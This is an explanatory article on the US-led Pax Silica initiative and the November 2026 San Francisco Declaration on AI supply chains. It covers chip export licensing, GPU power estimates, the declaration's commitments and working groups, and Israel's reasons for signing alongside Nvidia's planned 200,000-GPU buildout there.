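# Why Israel, Qatar and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains

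## What is Pax Silica, and why do these countries need Washington for AI chips?

The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity is an agreement between the United States and nine partner governments on protecting the technologies and infrastructure behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were among those that signed it on 15 November 2026. News of large chip supplies for Qatar and Israel followed within about two weeks, raising the question of whether signing the declaration led to the supplies.

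The declaration is part of Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"), a US-led initiative begun in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, defines the initiative's purpose as securing the supply chains for AI and other advanced technologies, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. In practice, much of this involves reducing dependence on China.

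Israel, Qatar and the UAE want large numbers of AI chips, processors built to train and run AI models, but none of them manufactures the leading ones. American companies design those chips, and American law still applies to them abroad. The three countries' dependence on Washington is older than Pax Silica and would exist without it.

### From the mine to the power station

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, listed the layers of the supply chain at an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank, as energy, minerals, components, machinery, manufacturing, data centres, models and apps. The American position varies greatly between layers.

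Washington's position is weakest at the start of the supply chain, with minerals, where it is a buyer worried about supply. A finished chip is mostly silicon, which is plentiful, but its minor ingredients and the equipment around it require materials that are harder to secure, such as gallium and the rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, polishing powders and precision motors. According to Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026), China mined 69.2 percent of the world's rare earths in 2024 and the United States 11.5 percent, excluding undocumented extraction. Refining is arguably the tighter constraint, since magnet factories can't use unrefined ore. *Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, traces the problem to 2010, when China suspended rare-earth exports to Japan after ships collided near disputed islands. The world grew more dependent on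 Chinese refineries over the next fifteen years, and in 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths and permanent magnets.

American companies, by contrast, dominate chip design. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that most large AI data centres run on. Its recent generations are Blackwell and the newer Rubin. Its main rivals outside China, such as AMD and Google, are also American, as are the leading suppliers of software for laying out chips.

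Nvidia owns no chip factories, though. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes its most advanced processors, using lithography machines, which project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced of these machines, which *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank the Elcano Royal Institute, describes as a bottleneck. Two Japanese firms make about half of the world's wafers, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that sits beside the processor. Manufacturing therefore depends on four or five allied economies. Taiwan, the most important of them, has an awkward diplomatic status. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* calls it "perhaps the most indispensable partner" of the United States in this field,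 yet Taiwan has not signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Instead, it issued a joint statement with Washington about the declaration in January 2026.

The US still has power over chip manufacturing abroad. US companies make some of the machines that every advanced chip factory needs, and the US government claims jurisdiction over many foreign-made chips if American technology, software or tools were used to make them. A processor shipped from Taiwan to Doha may therefore need US permission even if it never passes through the United States.

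Servers, data centres and power come next. Assemblers, many of them Taiwanese, mount the processors on boards and stack the boards in racks with networking and cooling equipment. American cloud companies run many of the world's big data centres, but a local firm can build and run one too. The United States has little legal control over a power station in Abu Dhabi. The Gulf states have energy, land and capital, but they can't produce the processors at home.

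Governments have other options, but none is very good. They can rent remote access to compute (processing capacity, measured in chips or in the electric power of the data centres that hold them), which lets them use chips over a network without importing them. But the machines are then subject to another country's law, which governments with sensitive data tend to dislike. They can also buy from the Chinese company Huawei, but its AI chips are slower and scarcer than Nvidia's, and buying them would mean a quarrel with Washington.

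### What an export licence is

An export licence is the US government's permission to ship a controlled product, such as an advanced AI chip, to a specific buyer abroad. The exporter applies to the Commerce Department and states the product, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. Officials from several departments then review the application. They can approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or take a long time to decide.

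The State Department is one of those reviewers. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*, published a week after the launch, reports the department's confirmation that it helps review every licence for advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, which is from the generation before Blackwell. So the department that recruits countries into Pax Silica also has a say in whether they get their chips. That gives governments a reason to stay on good terms with Helberg's office, though it doesn't show that anyone there has traded a licence for a country's signature.

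The practical effects of this dependence are clearest in the UAE. In 2025 the country waited months for approval to import advanced chips for its data centre projects, including the planned Stargate UAE campus outside Abu Dhabi, the regional business outlet EnterpriseAM reported. The approvals came that November, with security conditions. Delay alone does damage, because a developer can build a data centre and sign power contracts on schedule but still have no chips to install, while competitors elsewhere are installing theirs.

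Qatar, like the UAE, needs American licences to import advanced chips, while Israel has had easier access. When Washington widened its chip controls in October 2023, the new licence requirement covered Qatar and the UAE but not Israel. Fifteen months later, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many advanced chips Israel could import as well, but the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. Because Washington could still restrict Israel's access, data centres there depend on American permission even when a particular shipment needs no individual licence.

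### How much electricity 100,000 chips need

Governments and companies announce AI projects sometimes in chips and sometimes in megawatts or gigawatts, so a conversion helps.

Nvidia's Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and draws roughly 120 kilowatts by the company's own figures. Dividing one by the other gives about 1.67 kilowatts per GPU. That is more than the GPU itself consumes, because the figure includes its share of the ordinary processors, network switches and other parts in the rack. For 100,000 GPUs:

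100,000 × 1.67 kilowatts ≈ 167 megawatts

The site also has to power its cooling and cover electrical losses. Engineers express this as a ratio of the power entering the site to the power reaching the computers. A ratio of 1.2 is a reasonable assumption for an efficient new building, and 1.4 for a less efficient one or one in a hot climate:

167 megawatts × 1.2 ≈ 200 megawatts

167 megawatts × 1.4 ≈ 233 megawatts

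Each Blackwell GPU therefore needs roughly two kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 200 megawatts, or a fifth of a gigawatt. At that rate, the full Stargate UAE campus, which EnterpriseAM reports is planned at 5 gigawatts, could hold about 2.5 million GPUs. Rubin racks draw considerably more power per GPU, so a site with the same power capacity would hold fewer of them but get more computing from each.

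Suppliers do not agree on what counts as a chip. A Blackwell GPU consists of two pieces of silicon in one package. In 2025 Nvidia decided to count the pieces separately and announced its Rubin rack as having 144 GPUs; it later went back to counting packages, and the same rack had 72. Nvidia also sells a "superchip", a board with two GPUs and one ordinary processor, so an order for 10,000 superchips contains 20,000 GPUs. Microsoft has described its licences for the UAE in equivalents of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, which makes the number much larger than the count of physical devices. Comparisons of chip totals from two announcements can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and sometimes by far more. Power is usually a safer measure, provided the figure refers to existing capacity and not to the final phase of a plan.

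### Pax Silica before November 2026

Helberg's initiative began with a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025, where the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The list of signatories comes from Singapore's digital ministry, whose permanent secretary took part in the summit (MDDI, 2025). Both the ministry and analysts at the Elcano Royal Institute described the declaration as non-binding, and the analysts found no new chip policy in it. Joining therefore did not entitle a country to a licence.

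Israel was a founding member of Pax Silica. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) names it as one, and Singapore's list from the week of the launch agrees. The UAE joined a month later, though some sources, including the Elcano analysis, count it among the founders.

Qatar signed before the UAE. Its minister of state for foreign trade, Ahmed bin Mohammed Al Sayed, and Helberg, for the United States, signed in Doha on 12 January 2026, according to Qatar News Agency's *Qatar, US Sign Pax Silica Declaration to Strengthen Cooperation in Advanced Technologies*. That day, Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) gave 15 January as the expected date for the UAE's signing, which seems to have taken place on the 14th. Helberg told reporters that the group was a "coalition of capabilities",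 with each country included for what its industries could contribute. Semafor described the programme more bluntly, as a crucial part of the administration's effort to push allies to stop working with rivals such as China.

India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway signed over the following months. The largest group joined around the second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) listed nine new parties: the European Commission, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. The Commission signed on behalf of the European Union, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August, ITIF counted 25 signatories.

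A larger figure, 35, also circulates, but it refers to the governments that signed a different document, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, at the June summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit* (2026). Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) describes all 35 as members of Pax Silica, but also notes that one of them, Bahrain, had not yet been admitted. The signatories pledged to favour pro-innovation regulation, expand access to compute and explore exporting packages of AI technology together. Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry described the statement as an annex to the declaration Qatar had signed in January.

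Alongside the summit, the United States, Israel and the UAE held what Helberg called their first trilateral economic dialogue. Erez Eskel, the head of Israel's National AI Directorate, and Saeed Bin Mubarak Al Hajeri, a UAE minister of state, represented their countries.

Helberg also announced programmes at the summit, where he called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. The most concrete was Pax Pass, a system for moving valuable AI goods through customs faster. It would verify cargo, use AI to assess each shipment's risk and give trusted shippers pre-approved processing. The system would start in Panama, backed by $50 million of American foreign assistance. A second programme, the Foundry School, would develop advanced manufacturing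 courses with Stanford University. There were also plans for "economic security zones", one of about 16 square kilometres in the Philippines, which Washington had announced in April, and another in Kazakhstan to protect mineral supplies.

It is unclear how much this had achieved by the summer. Jeffrey Bean, a technology policy fellow at the think tank ORF America who supports the initiative, wrote in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that there were "few tangible outcomes to date". He named Pax Pass and the Foundry School as notable exceptions, and pointed to a proposed investment fund involving Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala that still needed some early successes. (Bean puts the funding request for Pax Pass at $50 billion, a thousand times the figure in news reports from the summit, apparently by mistake.) He also thought that Pax Pass, a scheme for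 speeding up trade, could help the United States enforce its export controls on AI chips through its real-time tracking.

### The term "SI"

In June the governments signed a statement on "AI Opportunity", but the November declaration uses the term "SI", short for "Super Intelligence". AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, and they disagree about when, or whether, such a system will exist. The US government uses SI more loosely, for advanced AI in general, and the declaration does the same. Press coverage of the signing used both vocabularies. The headline of Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) refers to securing "super intelligence supply chains", while Israel National News wrote of "critical AI technologies".

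## What does the declaration commit its signatories to?

The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration agreed on a broad description of what needs protecting in the AI supply chain and said they would protect it together. Press accounts of the text mention no promise of chips. The signatories were the seven countries from Pax Silica's December 2025 launch (the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom) and three that joined in early 2026 (India, Qatar and the UAE). They signed on 15 November 2026 at a "Founders Retreat" that Helberg had convened in San Francisco.

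Most members of Pax Silica were not among the ten signatories. The European Commission was the most notable absentee. Drawing on the Financial Times, the Chinese news report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026) said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were likely to sign within days. It also described worries in some EU countries that Washington's rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology.

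### Two classes of protected assets

The first class is "sensitive technologies". It covers goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities that are essential to SI supply chains, as Times of Oman reported from the State Department's release. An item qualifies if a hostile actor who stole, acquired or received it illegally could gain a significant military or intelligence advantage, gain undue economic leverage, or put national and economic security at risk.

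The second class, "critical infrastructure", consists of the physical and digital systems that support those supply chains and essential services. Examples include ports, terminals, transport and energy networks, communications, and the digital platforms that coordinate them. A system qualifies if its disruption, degradation or hostile control, or a leak of the data flowing through it, could significantly harm the signatories' economic functions or essential services.

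The Nvidia GPUs in a Doha data centre are sensitive technologies, because a hostile military could use them. The substation that powers the data centre is probably critical infrastructure because the computers stop if it fails, even though nobody would gain much by stealing a transformer. The port where the servers arrived is probably critical infrastructure too. A rare earth refinery might count as a sensitive technology even if its output was never used in weapons, because controlling it could give a hostile state economic leverage.

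These tests would probably cover every important part of the AI industry. The commitments depend heavily on the words "significant" and "undue", and the governments have not settled what these mean in practice. 凤凰网 notes that the governments have no common list of controlled technologies. American export rules, by contrast, set numerical thresholds for a chip's processing performance, so an exporter can calculate whether a product falls under them. Under the declaration, Israel could treat a product as sensitive while Qatar did not, and both could reasonably claim to be following the text.

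### Coercion, dependence and enforcement

The signatories start from the principle that economic security is fundamental to national security. Several clauses follow from it.

The signatories recognised the importance of addressing economic coercion, supply disruptions and "non-market" practices. Economic coercion means using trade to force a political concession, and governments have in mind cases like China's suspension of rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010. The term "non-market" practices usually refers to state subsidies and the dumping of cheap goods. But recognising that a problem matters is a weak commitment. If China cut off Japan's supplies again, nothing in the reported wording would oblige Qatar to share its own stocks or impose a tariff. EU law goes further, and since 2023 has allowed the bloc to retaliate with trade restrictions when another country tries to coerce a member.

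The signatories want to reduce "excessive" reliance on particular suppliers by building diversified and trusted supply chains. In AI, Israel, Qatar and the UAE depend most heavily on American chips, but the clause is hardly aimed at that dependence, since the United States is the trusted supplier.

The enforcement clause probably matters most to a chip buyer. It calls for governments to strengthen enforcement of their national policies for protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from undue access, influence or control. It creates no common policy, so each government would enforce its own. But if a company in Dubai diverted licensed GPUs by reselling them to a buyer the licence did not allow, American officials could cite this clause when asking the Emirati authorities to act.

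Much of this was already in the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the initiative's founding text, whose signatories called a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". Passages quoted by the Azerbaijani news site Azernews also cover excessive dependencies, non-market practices, a level playing field and "undue access, influence, or control". The main additions in November were the two definitions, the working groups and an explicit statement that protecting these assets is a shared task.

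The older text is, if anything, more generous on access to technology. Its signatories said they would "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, meaning everything from chips to applications. In November, the San Francisco Declaration's signatories underscored the importance of mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies, by Times of Oman's account. Qatar and the UAE had already signed the older text in January, so they gained little by signing again if they wanted a written commitment on chips.

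### Five proposed working groups

The signatories proposed five working groups to turn these principles into practical cooperation. Any new benefit or burden for a chip buyer would most likely come from these groups. Their descriptions are short, so what each group would do is partly guesswork.

The group on pro-innovation policy frameworks follows on from the joint statement of June 2026, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised as putting growth ahead of strict AI regulation. A buyer might have to keep its rules on data and AI models light enough for American cloud companies to operate comfortably. Qatar and the UAE would have little to change, since neither has an AI law as extensive as the EU's, but the request would be more awkward for Europeans.

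A second group would promote SI adoption in important sectors of the economy. If a state hospital system or an oil company starts using AI heavily, it needs compute, which gives its government a civilian reason to ask for chips. Washington also has an interest in adoption, because a buyer that uses American models and cloud services along with the chips will find it harder to switch to Huawei later. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank's analysis of India's membership, describes Pax Silica as the front end of an effort to promote the American technology stack and contain Chinese technology.

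The third of the five groups covers supply chain cooperation "across the SI technology stack" and comes closest to what Israel and the Gulf states want. A buyer could use the group's meetings to complain about slow deliveries or licences, and a government with a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) could offer money for mines or factories in return for goodwill. But the group would have no power to issue export licences.

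The fourth group, on "safe harbours and supply chain security hubs", matters most to port states such as the UAE and Singapore. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes its subject as secure industrial hubs. A hub could be a port with stricter cargo checks and faster clearance for approved shippers, which would bring in business and make diversion harder. It could also be much larger, like the zone planned in the Philippines. Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of people there have protested against the plan. A host government would want to know who owns the land, whose law applies and whether the hub would become a military target. Helberg raised the last possibility in June, when he spoke of a world in which "the chokepoints, corridors, cables and ports, become the battlefield"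 (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026).

The fifth group would deal with SI security and resilience. It is the most likely source of new obligations for chip buyers, such as reporting where the chips are, screening customers who rent them remotely, or removing Chinese equipment from data centres. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026), an article in the UAE's main English-language newspaper, put security first and presented the declaration as an effort to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Buyers might willingly accept such obligations if doing so made their next licence easier to get, but the signatories have not announced such an exchange.

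### Does it bind anyone?

The declaration is an agreement to cooperate politically. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that it creates no automatic tariffs or trade bans and no treaty-like legal obligations. Specific measures will depend on later decisions by the participants. 凤凰网 adds that the ten signatories have not set up a binding joint system of export restrictions against China. A government that ignored the declaration would not be breaking international law, but it would risk Washington's displeasure, which is a serious matter for a country waiting for chips.

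The declaration does not name China, but Bureaucracy Times points out that the language on coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised technology transfers fits it, and Beijing promptly objected. India and the Gulf states trade heavily with China and would find an openly anti-Chinese text harder to sign. Washington also had reason to be tactful because Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping that Thursday, as Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) noted.

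The reported text contains no commitments on chip quantities, faster chip licensing or exemption from American chip controls. Accounts of the declaration mention no deadline, even for setting up the working groups, and no inspection or reporting procedure for checking whether signatories comply. Bureaucracy Times concludes that the declaration leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments and how Congress and the public could judge the results.

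### The money around it

The two sums of US money often mentioned alongside the declaration predate it, and neither would pay for chips in Israel or the Gulf.

The larger is $250 million for a Pax Silica Fund. On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to allocate this amount, in foreign assistance, to critical minerals, manufacturing assets and semiconductor supply-chain infrastructure, and that it would work with Congress on the funding. Such an announcement comes before Congress appropriates the money, the department obligates it by signing a contract or grant, and the department pays it out. Bureaucracy Times searched the records and could not establish how much of the $250 million had been appropriated, obligated or paid out.

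Even if all $250 million arrives, it is a small sum for this industry, where one large data centre costs billions of dollars. The department expects private investors and sovereign wealth funds to add to it. Qatar and the UAE own some of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds, so they look more like contributors than recipients.

The smaller sum is up to $50 million for checking cargo. On 12 August the State Department invited bids to build a platform it calls the Silicon Highway, starting in Panama. This appears to be the Pax Pass scheme that Helberg announced in June, because the country, budget and functions match. Shippers would attach cryptographic proof of what a consignment contains, and software would check it against manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. Applications closed on 20 August.

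The public listing allows for up to three awards of as much as $50 million each but gives the programme's estimated total funding as $0. The department told applicants that the $50 million would cover both the Panama pilot and a possible expansion to other countries. Bureaucracy Times says the zero doesn't prove the money is missing. By 17 November, it had been unable to verify that anyone had won an award or started work, though an award could exist without appearing in public records.

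If the system later spread to a port such as Jebel Ali in Dubai, the UAE would have to decide how much of its commercial shipping data to share, and with whom. It would also need a procedure for companies that the software wrongly flagged or that failed to get trusted-shipper status. National customs officers would still make the final decision on each shipment, under national law, but a risk score that determines who waits could still affect trade considerably.

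### Is a loose text useful?

The declaration can easily be read as empty. Much of it repeats a text that the same governments had already signed, the working groups are only proposals, and a signatory could arguably comply by carrying on as before. Critics had made similar complaints about Pax Silica as a whole. Bean, who defends the initiative, reports that they call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

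The declaration is not binding, but non-binding agreements on technology have worked before. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main export-control group, is not a treaty either. Its members, about 40 countries, coordinate their controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. They agree on detailed lists of products, and each country then makes the lists binding on exporters through its own law. Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE are not members, although Israel follows the lists voluntarily. The declaration gives these four countries a shared definition of sensitive technology with six signatories that are members.

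Helberg defended the declaration in remarks to the Financial Times, which 凤凰网 relayed, saying that the design of a chip, the machines that make it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. He considered the declaration important because the participants had agreed to treat the security of all these as a shared responsibility. A treaty to the same effect would take years to negotiate and ratify, and Nvidia would release several new generations of chips in that time.

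Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works because it has lists, the declaration so far has only definitions. If the working groups produce a list of products or a common standard for guarding data centres, the signatories' customs and licensing officials will have something to apply.

Resistance in Europe is some evidence that governments take the declaration seriously. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition there to the new phase of Pax Silica. Officials would have had little reason to resist a declaration they thought meant nothing. They may have expected Washington to cite its broad wording later to support specific requests. Israel, Qatar and the UAE could face the same requests, and they signed on the first day.

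## Why did Israel sign?

Israel's government presented the declaration as a way to stay technologically independent by working with allies. Erez Askal (also spelled Eskel), the former intelligence commander who heads the National AI Directorate in the prime minister's office, said that "true technological sovereignty is not built in isolation" and called the approach "Collaborative Sovereignty". Israel National News explained the phrase as countries working together to protect their technological capabilities while depending less on external suppliers.

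The phrase seems to be Israel's own. Israel National News reported that the declaration was meant to advance the concept, but the passages that Times of Oman quotes from it mention only "aligned partners" and defending "the prosperity and independence of our peoples". "External" presumably means outside the coalition, since Israel depends on American companies for its AI chips and has no plan to stop. So the idea is roughly that a small country can't make everything itself, but it can choose whom to depend on and give those partners reasons to depend on it.

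Askal offered Israel's experience in defence and cybersecurity to help protect the strategic infrastructure of Pax Silica's members, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израиль подписал международную декларацию о защите критически важных технологий* (2026). Israel also presented the model of its National Institute for Impact-Driven Artificial Intelligence (NIIA), which tries to get advanced AI into practical use across the economy. The two offers fit two of the proposed working groups, on SI security and on SI adoption. A common security standard for data centres would also bring business to the companies that sell the security, many of which are Israeli.

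None of the remarks quoted in these reports is about obtaining chips.

### What Israel brings

Israel's main contribution to AI hardware is the network between the chips. Training a large model means splitting the work across thousands of GPUs, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. If the network is slow, these expensive GPUs sit idle. Mellanox, based in Yokneam in northern Israel, specialised in fast connections for supercomputers, and Nvidia bought it in 2020 for about $7 billion. Nvidia's current InfiniBand and Spectrum-X networking products grew out of that business.

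Nvidia's Israeli engineers now work on much more than cables and switches. Rosen, citing the Israeli business newspaper Globes, wrote that Nvidia built its Rubin supercomputer largely on technology developed in Israel. The company also plans a campus for thousands of employees in Kiryat Tivon, near Haifa. *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (Globes, 2026) links to an earlier Globes report that Nvidia Israel's revenue reached $21 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

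Israel's role in designing Nvidia's networking technology makes it valuable to the coalition, but it gives the Israeli government limited leverage because the designs belong to Nvidia, an American company. Israel could hardly withhold them from Nvidia in the way that China can restrict exports of rare earths from its own refineries.

Israel also has chip plants. Intel makes processors in Kiryat Gat, and Tower Semiconductor makes specialised chips, including analogue and optical ones, in Migdal HaEmek. Neither plant makes the leading AI processors. Israel has also produced cybersecurity companies such as Check Point and Wiz. Google agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion in 2025.

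The AI directorate sees Israel's strengths more narrowly. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*, the directorate identified two: combining AI with cybersecurity, and devising practical solutions for the field, such as against drones or in emergency surgery. The newspaper had reported in June that Israel was behind in AI more broadly and was trying to catch up.

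### A shortage of computers

Israel has little compute for a country with so many AI engineers. Globes reports an estimate that 200,000 new GPUs would increase the number dedicated to local AI processing 20-fold, which implies that Israel has about 10,000 now. One data centre in Beit Yehoshua, north of Tel Aviv, holds 4,000 of them.

The state has tried to add computing capacity by choosing Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, to build a national supercomputer. In the Israel Innovation Authority's *Nebius selected to establish Israel's national supercomputer*, chief executive Dror Bin described AI as part of an "international technological arms race" and said Israel had to keep investing in infrastructure to maintain its position.

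Nvidia's own computers in Israel do little to fill the gap. The company built a supercomputer called Israel-1 and has been planning a much larger data centre, costing about $1.5 billion, in the Mevo Carmel industrial zone near Yokneam. eWeek's *Nvidia Plans $1.5B Investment in Israeli Data Center Facility* put the potential capacity of data centres in that area at 100 megawatts. But Pletenets, a Times of Israel blogger, writes that the Nvidia facility is for the company's internal use and will not serve cloud customers.

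### The plan for 200,000 GPUs

Nvidia announced what it called a massive AI infrastructure buildout in Israel on 30 November 2026, fifteen days after the signing and a week after Jensen Huang returned as its chief executive. According to the company's press release, four partners (Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI) will deploy more than 200,000 Blackwell and Rubin GPUs in phases through 2030.

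Some coverage gave the impression that Nvidia itself would build the data centres. Nvidia is the supplier. The four partners will build and operate the computing facilities and rent out the processing capacity, and three of them will lease space from Israeli property and infrastructure companies. The plans differ considerably in how definite they are, judging by Globes and The Jerusalem Post's *New Nvidia 'AI factory' announced in Israel with 200,000 AI GPUs*:

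| Company | GPUs | Data centre space | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius (Netherlands) | Tens of thousands, Blackwell and Rubin | Leases from Mega Or | More than 200 megawatts under contract; installation in progress |
| SDS AI (Israel) | 30,240 Rubin for 2027; 100,000 in total by 2029 | Builds its own | First batch due in 2027; the rest planned in phases |
| Crusoe (United States) | Tens of thousands, Rubin | Works with local partners | Planned in phases |
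| Highrise AI (United States) | No figure given | Works with Kardan | Planned |

Nebius's part is the most certain. It began installing Blackwell GPUs in Israel about a year before the announcement, and in November it exercised an option to lease another 67 megawatts. SDS's first batch also looks like a real order, since 30,240 GPUs would fill exactly 420 racks of 72. The later phases are much less certain. Globes notes that Nvidia typically markets its chips two years ahead, so a figure for 2029 or 2030 is less reliable than one for 2027. Nvidia will also be selling newer generations by then, which the buyers may want instead.

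The total number of processors is a little unclear. Nvidia counts more than 200,000 GPUs and separately lists its Grace and Vera CPUs, the ordinary processors that work beside them. Globes cites estimates of more than 150,000 Blackwell and Rubin processors plus tens of thousands of CPUs, which suggests that some of its sources added the two to reach 200,000.

Nvidia did not disclose the cost. Xinhua's *NVIDIA unveils major AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) cites media estimates of $20 billion to $30 billion, and Globes gives $25 billion to $30 billion. The Globes range works out at $125,000 to $150,000 per GPU, far more than a GPU alone costs, so the estimates probably cover complete systems and perhaps some of the construction.

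Al-Monitor's *Nvidia announces 200,000-chip plan for Israel a week after Huang’s return* (2026) notes that the company did not specify locations either. SDS already operates in Modi'in and Beit Yehoshua. It has also asked for grid connections in Shoham, Or Yehuda and Nesher, and another in Modi'in.

The declaration can't explain Israel's chip deal, because the companies had already signed the contracts. Globes describes them as agreements signed "in recent months", and Nvidia described the buildout as already underway. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) also shows that a company announced Israel's deal, whereas the Commerce Department announced Qatar's chips. Israel's signature might still help with later phases.

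### Can Israel power them?

A Blackwell GPU uses 2 to 2.3 kilowatts, including cooling, so 200,000 of them would need about 400 to 467 megawatts. Globes reports estimates of 450 to 500 megawatts, which is plausible because many of the GPUs will be Rubins, which use more power.

That would be around 3 percent of Israel's peak summer demand. Israel generates practically all its own electricity and lacks the strong connections to neighbours' grids that would let it import some of this power. It would need enough power stations, and enough transmission capacity to the right places, to supply a load that runs day and night.

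Licensing is a more immediate problem. Israel's electricity regulator stopped issuing licences to data centre developers in July 2026 and had not resumed by the time of Nvidia's announcement. Globes argues that the Nvidia deals make it certain that development will continue despite the restrictions. That seems too optimistic, because an agreement to supply chips doesn't secure a grid connection.

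Developers have asked for far more power than the Nvidia plan requires. SDS's four requests range from 180 to 875 megawatts each, so the largest alone exceeds the estimate for all 200,000 GPUs. Only Mega Or, Nebius's landlord, has requested more in total. Globes cites an estimate that SDS will build only one or two of its four projects. Developers who don't know which site will get a connection have an obvious reason to apply for several, but this makes it hard for the grid operator to tell real demand from speculation.

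Land is scarce for similar reasons. Shoham, Or Yehuda and Modi'in are all in crowded central Israel, where data centres compete with housing and other industry for sites and grid capacity.

### Insurance against another quota

The Biden administration's short-lived rule of January 2025 had shown that Israel's easier access to American chips could change. The rule exempted 18 close partners from national limits, including Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which all later signed the San Francisco Declaration. It left Israel off that list and put it in the middle group with Qatar, the UAE, India and Singapore.

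The basic limit for a country in that group was about 50,000 advanced GPUs from 2025 to 2027, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A government could double its limit by reaching a security agreement with Washington, and approved cloud companies had separate allowances. The plan for Israel involves four times as many GPUs as the basic limit. The gap in computing power is wider because a Blackwell GPU has more than twice the processing performance of an H100.

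A later administration could write a similar rule, and a founding member of the main American coalition on AI supply chains would be harder to leave off the next list of close partners. This was plausibly one of Israel's motives for signing, though Israeli officials have not said so in public.

Israel has also sought closer ties with the United States through direct agreements. In January 2026 the two governments issued a joint statement launching a strategic partnership on AI, research and critical technologies. The statement is a political commitment and can't authorise chip shipments. A three-way dialogue with the UAE followed in June.

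Israel may also have signed because that was the default choice. It had helped to found Pax Silica, and all the other founders were signing. The new text was non-binding and repeated much of what Israel had already accepted.

### Doubts about dependence

Six days before the signing, Askal sounded much more wary of foreign technology in a speech at Tel Aviv University. He warned that countries without a plan for controlling AI in their infrastructure would lose large parts of their sovereignty to foreign companies within five to seven years, The Jerusalem Post reported. He expected AI to run electricity, water and healthcare, and warned that a state that had outsourced those systems could lose control of them during a geopolitical crisis.

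Askal wanted Israel to work with the leading foreign AI companies while developing its own capabilities and data centres, and to keep control of the AI in critical services. This is compatible with "Collaborative Sovereignty", but his speech focused on the risks of dependence, whereas the announcement focused on the benefits of alliance.

The Nvidia plan addresses only part of his concern. It would put the computers on Israeli soil, under Israeli law, but foreign companies would operate much of the capacity, and foreign customers may use a good deal of it. SDS, the only Israeli operator, already serves Google and Microsoft, and it advertises its planned sites as places where global AI companies can train their next models. The companies have not said how much capacity they will reserve for Israeli start-ups, researchers or public services.

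The government has little money of its own to change this. Askal's directorate started with 20 positions and a budget of NIS 120 million, roughly $40 million, mostly for 2026. From 2027, the government plans to give it NIS 13 million a year for salaries and running costs. Those sums can pay for policy work and pilot projects, but not for a large data centre.

Israel also depends heavily on Nvidia as an employer and exporter. In August 2026 the Israeli business site CTech reported that the company accounted for 90 percent of Israel's production abroad, which had reached NIS 25.4 billion. This output counts toward Israel's GDP although the manufacturing happens elsewhere. It raises the headline growth figures without a matching rise in activity inside the country, and one American company's fortunes can noticeably change Israel's GDP.

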